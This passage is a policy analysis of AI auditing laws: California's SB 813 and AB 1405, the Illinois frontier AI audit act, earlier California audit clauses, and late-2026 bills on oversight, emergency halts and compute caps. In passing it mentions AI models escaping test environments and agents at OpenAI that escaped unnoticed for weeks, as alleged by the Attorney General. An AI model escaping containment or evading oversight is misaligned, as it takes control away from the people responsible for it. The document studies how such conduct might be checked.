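- whether the company has followed its own safety rules, if these are within the audit's scope
- anything the auditor couldn't assess, including gaps in its access.

The requirement to disclose gaps in access is very useful. If a developer refused an auditor access to the model, the auditor would have to record any material gap this left, so a reader could tell that nobody outside the company had checked the 48 percent. However, the report only has to go to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to show it to anyone. The auditor has to keep the report for ten years, so the state might obtain it later.

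The rules on independence are much more detailed than SB 1047's. An auditor can't review its own work, so a consulting firm that helped write a developer's safety plan couldn't audit it a year later. People who worked for the developer on the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before taking part, and no one taking part can negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit.

Lawmakers weakened the bill by removing a one-year ban on auditors taking jobs with companies they had audited. The ban was in the version that the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analyzed. Without it, an auditor could apply to a company days after signing a favorable report on it.

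Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead of these, and the agency must pass complaints about them to the state's accountancy board. This should bring large accounting firms into the market quickly. The accountants' code requires professional competence, but it wasn't designed for judging whether a biology test could mislead people, so a lot will depend on which specialists the firms hire.

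The punishment for breaking the rules is removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. AB 1405 sets no fines of its own.

Registration could also be expensive. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), the agency expected the 2025 version to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, and the law lets it recover its reasonable costs through fees. If 50 auditors registered and covered the full cost, each would owe between $100,000 and $200,000 a year. If 500 registered, each would owe a tenth of that. The final version may cost less to run, and the legislature could fund part of it, but a high fee would hurt small nonprofits like METR more than it would hurt a global accounting firm.

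### Does any developer have to hire an auditor?

SB 813 explicitly does not require anyone to engage an independent verification organization (IVO) or be audited to develop or operate AI in California. AB 1405 doesn't require audits either, but it sets rules for how auditors must behave if someone hires them.

The news site StateScoop referred to "California's new audit requirements", which is accurate only in that auditors will have new requirements to meet. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, more accurately called SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework".

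The same press release correctly gives 1 January as the date SB 813 takes effect, but the agency has another year after that to decide what an IVO is. Developers are therefore unlikely to find one in early 2027.

### What did supporters and critics want?

Supporters mostly saw the two laws as groundwork. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told lawmakers that there were no consistent requirements for testing advanced AI and no reliable way to tell who was qualified to do it. It especially liked the commission, because a standing body could update its standards as the technology changed, while standards written into the statute might be out of date before they took effect.

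The California Chamber of Commerce objected to the same commission. It argued that seven people couldn't understand AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field, whereas established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. TechNet worried about a patchwork of state schemes, since Ohio and Connecticut were working on similar ones with different assumptions.

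Lawmakers dropped the commission, largely giving the critics what they wanted, but the Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, still opposed the bill. In a letter of 25 August, it welcomed the change but called a state system for designating auditors "premature" because California hadn't yet decided which uses of AI needed an audit, or what an audit should examine.

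This makes some sense, because it's hard to say who is qualified for a job before anyone has described it. The group also pointed out that SB 813 doesn't require an IVO to have minimum experience or to prove that its methods work, so a state label could make a weak firm look better than it is.

Industry groups objected to proposals for compulsory audits on the grounds that there were no standards or professional rules for auditors. But when lawmakers proposed to create some, the Business Software Alliance replied that they should first decide where audits were necessary. If California followed both recommendations, each step would have to wait for the other. The Alliance instead wanted companies to assess their own risks and governments to rely on international standards. Those standards could help auditors a great deal, but self-assessment has the same weakness as SB 53's disclosures.

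Its best point was that the lawsuit clause, which lets courts take an audit into account, may make companies feel they have to get one to defend themselves. It asked lawmakers to add that the absence of an audit couldn't by itself prove negligence, but they didn't. Critics saw this pressure as a flaw, but the clause is one of the few parts of SB 813 that might lead to more audits.

### Can a profession grow without compulsory customers?

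A market for AI audits can develop to some extent without a legal mandate. METR and Apollo Research began their work when no law required developers to use them. Companies have long paid Underwriters Laboratories to certify electrical goods because buyers avoid products without a trusted mark. They also pay security firms to break into their networks and pay "bug bounties" to strangers who find flaws. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers will also create demand for audits by offering better terms to businesses that use audited models.

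These examples work because someone with money cares about the result. That may not be true of catastrophic risk from AI. A customer who buys a chatbot to answer emails wants it to be accurate and to keep data private, but would gain little from knowing that an auditor had checked its biology test, because most of the benefit would go to strangers. Insurers may not help much either, since some have started to exclude harm from AI altogether.

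Surveys suggest more demand than this. In a 2024 KPMG survey of over 1,800 companies, 91 percent of business leaders called regular audits the most effective way to ensure ethical AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025). But respondents could endorse audits without committing to pay for them.

The same analysis has better evidence for the opposite view, that requiring audits creates auditors. When the Business Software Alliance complained that AI auditing was in its infancy, committee staff answered that many firms already existed, largely because New York City had made audits of hiring tools mandatory in 2021. The privacy group Oakland Privacy made the argument more generally, telling the Senate Judiciary Committee that new markets cause people "to pivot to fill the void".

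New York's experience suggests that requiring audits quickly creates more auditing firms, but it doesn't show that a mandate produces good auditors. Some of the city's audits relied on made-up data, and many others on incomplete data. Standards and supervision are also needed to make auditors competent.

A voluntary system also lets careless companies save money by declining audits, while careful companies have little to fear from an audit and may want one to show customers. Brundage and colleagues share this concern and note that some developers barely sell to businesses, so business customers can't pressure them to be audited. They are unsure whether market pressure is enough without binding rules.

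In 2024, Anthropic expected the law to eventually require some outside testing but thought the details needed years of experiment. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and compared frontier models to airplanes. A company that already pays for outside reviews has an obvious commercial reason to want its competitors to pay too, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong. Anthropic also suggested government money or a shared fund for evaluators, which would help new ones survive without depending on a single developer.

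Auditors would need the help because frontier developers are a very small market. Seven audits at $1 million each would bring in $7 million a year, hardly enough to support a profession, even if all seven were compulsory. Auditors would probably have to earn much of their income from other work, such as auditing hiring tools or companion chatbots. Two California bills of 2026, AB 2023 and SB 1119, proposed yearly audits for companion chatbots. That work would pay for general audit skills but not for many experts in biological weapons, so public or pooled money seems necessary to fund the rarest specialists.

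California's two laws make most sense if audits later become mandatory. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step towards audit requirements and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Illinois had already made yearly audits compulsory for large frontier developers in July, so some of the demand for audits may come from there.

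California should have its criteria for IVOs by January 2028 and its register of auditors by January 2029, a year before the audit requirement that lawmakers cut from SB 53 would have started.

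## How do the audit mandates of 2026 differ from the one California dropped?

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The bill had passed the state House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Its audits start in 2028, two years before the ones lawmakers cut from SB 53 would have begun.

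Most of the Illinois act follows SB 53 closely, including the definitions, the ten topics a framework must cover and the ban on false statements. The audit clause is much more like SB 1047's, and likewise requires a "detailed assessment" of internal controls and a lead auditor's signature. Illinois has roughly combined SB 53's duties with SB 1047's audit requirement, which California never tried.

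### What the Illinois act requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers, defined as in SB 53, to hire an auditor. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes, but large developers don't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days to hire an auditor.

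From 2027, large developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The agency will publish a list of the companies that have filed, which should mostly prevent a problem found in New York City, where an outsider who finds no hiring audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. But a company that wrongly considers itself exempt still won't appear on the list, and the fine for not filing is only $1,000 a day.

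Every year, the auditor must check whether the developer complied with section 10 of the act, which requires a developer to:

- publish a framework, follow it and review it annually
- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model
- send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use
- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk
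- redact published documents only for permitted reasons, such as trade secrets or public safety.

The ban on false statements makes this audit broader than it first appears. If the developer in the biological weapons example publishes its 48 percent score, the auditor has to consider whether that number is true, most obviously by reading the test log. The auditor might even object to a poor test, because a company could ask its model 200 badly chosen questions, exactly as its framework promised, and then mislead the public by announcing that the model posed little biological risk. But the act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so auditors will probably object to poor tests only in bad cases.

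The Illinois auditor doesn't have to check incident reporting or whistleblower protection, because they are in other sections of the act. Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but nobody outside the company has to look for unreported ones. Illinois also copied SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, so the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would probably have fallen outside its law too. The auditor might still learn of such an event while checking whether the company followed its own framework, which has to cover incident response and models that get around oversight.

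#### The auditor's independence and access

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

These rules would stop a developer from hiring a firm that owned its shares. They may not stop it from hiring the consultants who wrote its safety plan the year before, because a past contract isn't obviously a "financial interest" in the company. California's AB 1405 bans that kind of self-review starting in 2029. In Illinois, the report only has to disclose the conflicts of interest of the people involved in the audit and explain how the firm manages them.

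Auditors get access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer can make them read sensitive files on its premises and forbid notes or copies, which seems reasonable for a file such as a list of the hardest steps in making a weapon. The text, like both California clauses, doesn't mention the model itself, so a developer could still refuse to let the auditor test it.

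#### The report and the fines

The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with section 10, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls. It must also explain the audit's methods and what kind of information the auditor reviewed, which lets readers see whether the auditor read raw test results or only the company's policies.

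Once the developer has the report, it gets 30 days to make a summary and a redacted version public. The agency and the Attorney General must also get the redacted version by then. But like SB 1047, the clause sets no deadline for the auditor to finish and doesn't define the period under review. The audited duties don't take full effect until January 2028, so the first reports may not appear until late that year or 2029.

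A large developer that fails to get an audit or violates its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Attorney General doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt. Even the $1 million maximum is well above Brundage and colleagues' estimate of what a basic audit costs, so a company that expected the state to enforce the law would have little financial reason to skip one.

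Suppose the developer released a major update in June 2028 without running its 200 questions. In California, the state would probably need a tip from an employee to find out. In Illinois, the auditor would ask for the test log, find there wasn't one, and report a material deviation. The Attorney General could then sue, but the model might have been on sale for nine months by then, and the act doesn't let an auditor delay a release.

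### The three audit clauses compared

The table shows SB 1047 as it reached Newsom in 2024, SB 53 as it stood after the committee vote in July 2025, and the Illinois act as signed.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53's 2030 clause | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed | Cut before passage | Law |
| First audits | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2030 | 1 January 2028 |
| Who needs an auditor | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs, and some who fine-tune them | Large developers, then defined by revenue over $100 million | Large frontier developers, with revenue over $500 million |
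| What the auditor checks | All the safety duties in one section, including "reasonable care" | Whether the developer followed its own plan | The framework, transparency reports, risk summaries and public statements about catastrophic risk |
| Vague promises | No specific rule | The auditor must list any that are too unclear to check | No specific rule |
| Auditing standards | Best practices and binding state regulations | No binding state rules | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices |
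| Required expertise | Left to state regulations | One expert in compliance and one in AI safety | Demonstrated competence, including experience of using frontier safety experts |
| Independence | "Independent", without a definition | "Independent" | No financial interest either way, and no pay that depends on the result |
| Access | Unredacted materials | Materials reasonably necessary | Materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules |
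| What the public sees | A redacted report | Anonymized information in a state report | A summary and a redacted report |
| What the state sees | A redacted report, and the full one on request | A confidential summary | A redacted report |
| Maximum fine for skipping the audit, if nobody is harmed or in danger | None, though a court could order an audit | $100,000, if the developer did it knowingly | $1 million, then $3 million |
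| Fines for auditors | Up to $50,000 for a first violation, more for later ones | Up to $10,000 | None in the act |

The Illinois audit requirement starts sooner than the clause California dropped, covers more, makes far more information public and sets much larger fines for developers. But it omits what was probably the best part of the California clause, the auditor's duty to point out promises too vague to check. In February 2026, OpenAI and the Midas Project argued over a sentence in OpenAI's framework that the company itself called ambiguous. An Illinois auditor facing that sentence would have to decide whether OpenAI had substantially complied, and might simply accept the company's reading.

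The comparison with SB 1047 is more mixed. The Illinois auditor doesn't have to decide whether a developer took "reasonable care" to prevent a disaster, which makes the job easier but also makes it easier for a company with a weak plan to pass. Under SB 1047, California's Attorney General could have asked for the full audit report. The Illinois act entitles the state only to the version "with redactions", so officials may have to sue or use other investigative powers to read what was removed, such as a page about a break-in. But the act exempts any unredacted audit reports the state holds from public records requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected officials to get some.

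The lack of fines for auditors in the Illinois act is hard to justify. An auditor who knowingly signs a false report could be sued under other laws, but the act penalizes only the developer. Illinois also has no rechecks of audits. In Gujarat, penalties did little to keep auditors honest because hardly anyone rechecked their work.

The act may also help California, because SB 53 requires a framework on the same ten topics. If a company used one framework in both states, an outside auditor would check it every year. If the published audit showed that the company had broken its framework, California's Attorney General could use that finding to bring a case under SB 53.

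The version of New York's RAISE Act that California committee staff compared with SB 53 in July 2025 required independent audits, but the enacted law doesn't, according to Morrison Foerster. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes Illinois's annual audit as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York.

### OpenAI and Anthropic support an audit

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill as it went through the legislature, according to the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper. This was a large change for OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 in August 2024 on the grounds that the federal government should regulate frontier models. A year later, it asked Newsom to let developers satisfy California's rules by signing European or federal agreements.

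The attack on Hugging Face can't explain the change, because it came in July and the Illinois legislature had finished with the bill in June. The wording of the act probably explains some of it. OpenAI didn't discuss the audit in its 2024 letter, and the Illinois act has no shutdown duty and creates no new right for victims to sue. The act also requires fairly little more of a company that already has to publish a framework in California.

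OpenAI still wants federal rules, but it now seems willing to accept state audits while it waits for them. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI supported SB 813 and AB 1405, California's two laws on AI auditors, while urging Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements.

Anthropic's support is less surprising, because the Illinois act avoids its main worry about SB 1047's audit, which was that the state could use its rules for auditors to dictate safety practices. In Illinois, no state agency writes the auditing rules, and the auditor mainly checks whether a company has kept its own promises. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025 even though the bill didn't require an audit, so it evidently didn't think one was essential. By June 2026, its chief executive was calling for mandatory outside testing.

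Trade groups have changed their position less, at least in California. The Business Software Alliance opposed both of the state's auditor laws in 2026, arguing that a separate California regime would add to regulatory fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing. Andreessen Horowitz had complained about the lack of settled standards two years earlier. OpenAI, a member of the Alliance, supported both laws, so legislators should probably ask which companies a trade group means when it says that "industry" rejects audits.

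The two developers' support makes it harder to claim that a yearly compliance audit is unworkable. But it doesn't show that the audit will be strict, because companies may support audits they expect to pass.

### California's governor comes back to outside testing

Newsom signed an executive order in September 2026 that led to a set of recommendations on AI safety, which the state released in Washington on 18 November. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) lists the main ones:

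- independent oversight and baseline safety standards for all AI developers
- independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment
- state authority to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency
- wider incident reporting, and outside verification of the measures that contain a model during testing
- power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

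Several of the recommendations resemble parts of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, and some go further. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their own models, whereas the recommendations would let the state order a shutdown. SB 1047 would have given auditors no clear right to test a model, but the recommendations call for independent testing from training onward.

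The new standards would cover all developers, so in this respect Newsom has been consistent with his 2024 complaint that a law focused on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Covering all developers would cost small companies more, and proposing it in 2024 might have drawn even louder opposition.

The recommendations aren't law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation. Newsom's office pointed to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from test environments, so the events of 2026 probably changed Newsom's position more than any argument about auditing did.

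### The bills of 7 December 2026

California's new legislative session opened on 7 December with several AI bills that are easy to confuse. Their details may change a great deal before any vote.

#### The Assure Act

The Assure Act would put outside auditors in AI companies and let state officials, in an emergency, stop a company from training a model, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Washenko adds that the act would extend California's rules to model development and to more companies.

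It isn't yet clear who wrote the Assure Act. AIAIAI.FYI credits only "California lawmakers". State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, is a plausible candidate, because Focal News reports that one of his new bills would require continuous human oversight of AI development by outside evaluators. McNerney has also proposed a pause on self-improving AI, and KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that combines such a pause with human oversight and emergency shutdown plans. But neither outlet calls his bill the Assure Act, so the match is a guess.

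The bill's effect will depend on what it means by "inside." Auditors could have a permanent desk at the company, or only the right to enter when they choose. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI staff missed signs for weeks that agents had escaped. A permanent auditor would have a much better chance of noticing a problem like that than a yearly visitor. But someone who works beside the same engineers every day may become reluctant to criticize them, especially if the developer pays for the audit. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by having the state choose and pay the auditors.

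The emergency power is the biggest departure from earlier bills. For about two weeks in June 2024, SB 1047 would have required an auditor's certificate before a developer could use or release a model, but even that version didn't give state officials a general power to halt training. A halt could prevent a disaster that a report would only describe afterwards, but a false alarm could leave a very expensive computing cluster idle. Lawmakers will need to decide what counts as an emergency, how long a halt can last and how quickly a company can appeal.

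#### McNerney's pause

McNerney has separately proposed a temporary pause on developing recursive self-improvement. This would be a limit on what companies may do, not an audit, although someone would have to check that they obeyed it.

His oversight bill depends on evaluators that Focal News describes as "established under a previous bill", presumably the independent verification organizations of SB 813. The state has until January 2028 to decide how to designate them. If the new bill became law in 2027 and took effect in January 2028, companies might have to accept oversight from organizations that didn't officially exist yet. SB 1047's audits would also have started before the rules for auditors were ready.

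#### Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act

State Senator Josh Becker announced his bill on 4 December in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* and introduced it three days later. Its sponsors include Attorney General Rob Bonta, as well as Encode and the Secure AI Project, two of the groups that had sponsored SB 53 and accepted the loss of its audit. Bonta sees the bill as a way to address the problems behind his lawsuit against OpenAI.

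The largest developers would publish monthly reports on how much computing power they use for safety and how much for making models more capable, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) explains that the bill would also cap the share of computing power companies devote to self-improvement and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. Cal OES would review both limits every quarter.

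The outlet's two reports differ on how the limits would work. One describes caps that Cal OES adjusts regularly, which would affect companies immediately. The other says the office would impose caps only after certain findings that AI is advancing too fast for safety, so they might never apply. According to the second report, Cal OES could also require companies to devote a set percentage of their computing to reducing risks.

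An evaluator under this bill would have a very different job from an auditor in Illinois. Computing power is easier to measure than "reasonable care", since a company's own systems record which chips ran which jobs, but deciding which jobs count as safety work is harder. A company could call training a model to find software flaws safety research because the model helps protect other systems, even though the same training makes it better at hacking. A required percentage for safety would give companies a strong reason to apply that label broadly.

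Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, without naming them, and that the cost of the evaluation was still unknown. Five labs reporting monthly would produce 60 reports a year. If checking each one took two people two weeks, the work would take 240 staff-weeks, or about six people working 40 weeks each. That looks manageable if the evaluators only check the computing figures, but looking into the research behind them every month would take many more people.

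### Could Congress override these laws?

The future of these mandates depends partly on Congress, because a federal law can override state laws. In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Massachusetts state senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), the draft would stop states from writing or enforcing laws on the development of any AI model for three years. Moore helped organize a letter against the provision from 203 legislators in 42 states.

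If a ban like that began in January 2027, it would last until January 2030. Illinois would lose at least its first two years of audits, and California couldn't enforce most of what its lawmakers proposed in December. Companies might dispute exactly what the ban covers, since a duty to publish a report when a model goes on sale arguably regulates the sale more than the development. That argument wouldn't apply to a requirement that an auditor work inside a company and watch it train models.

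The Illinois act lets developers comply by following a federal law instead, but only if that law requires outside audits and incident reports at least roughly as strict as the state's. The federal audits would also have to cover incident reporting, which the state's own audit clause leaves out. This arrangement works only if Congress leaves the states free to enforce their laws, because Illinois can't set conditions on a federal law that overrides its own.

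At the signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's recommendations or treat them as a minimum that states could exceed. A federal law with its own audit requirement could replace the state mandates with little loss and would cover developers nationwide. If Congress instead banned state laws without requiring audits, developers could decide for themselves whether to hire an auditor.
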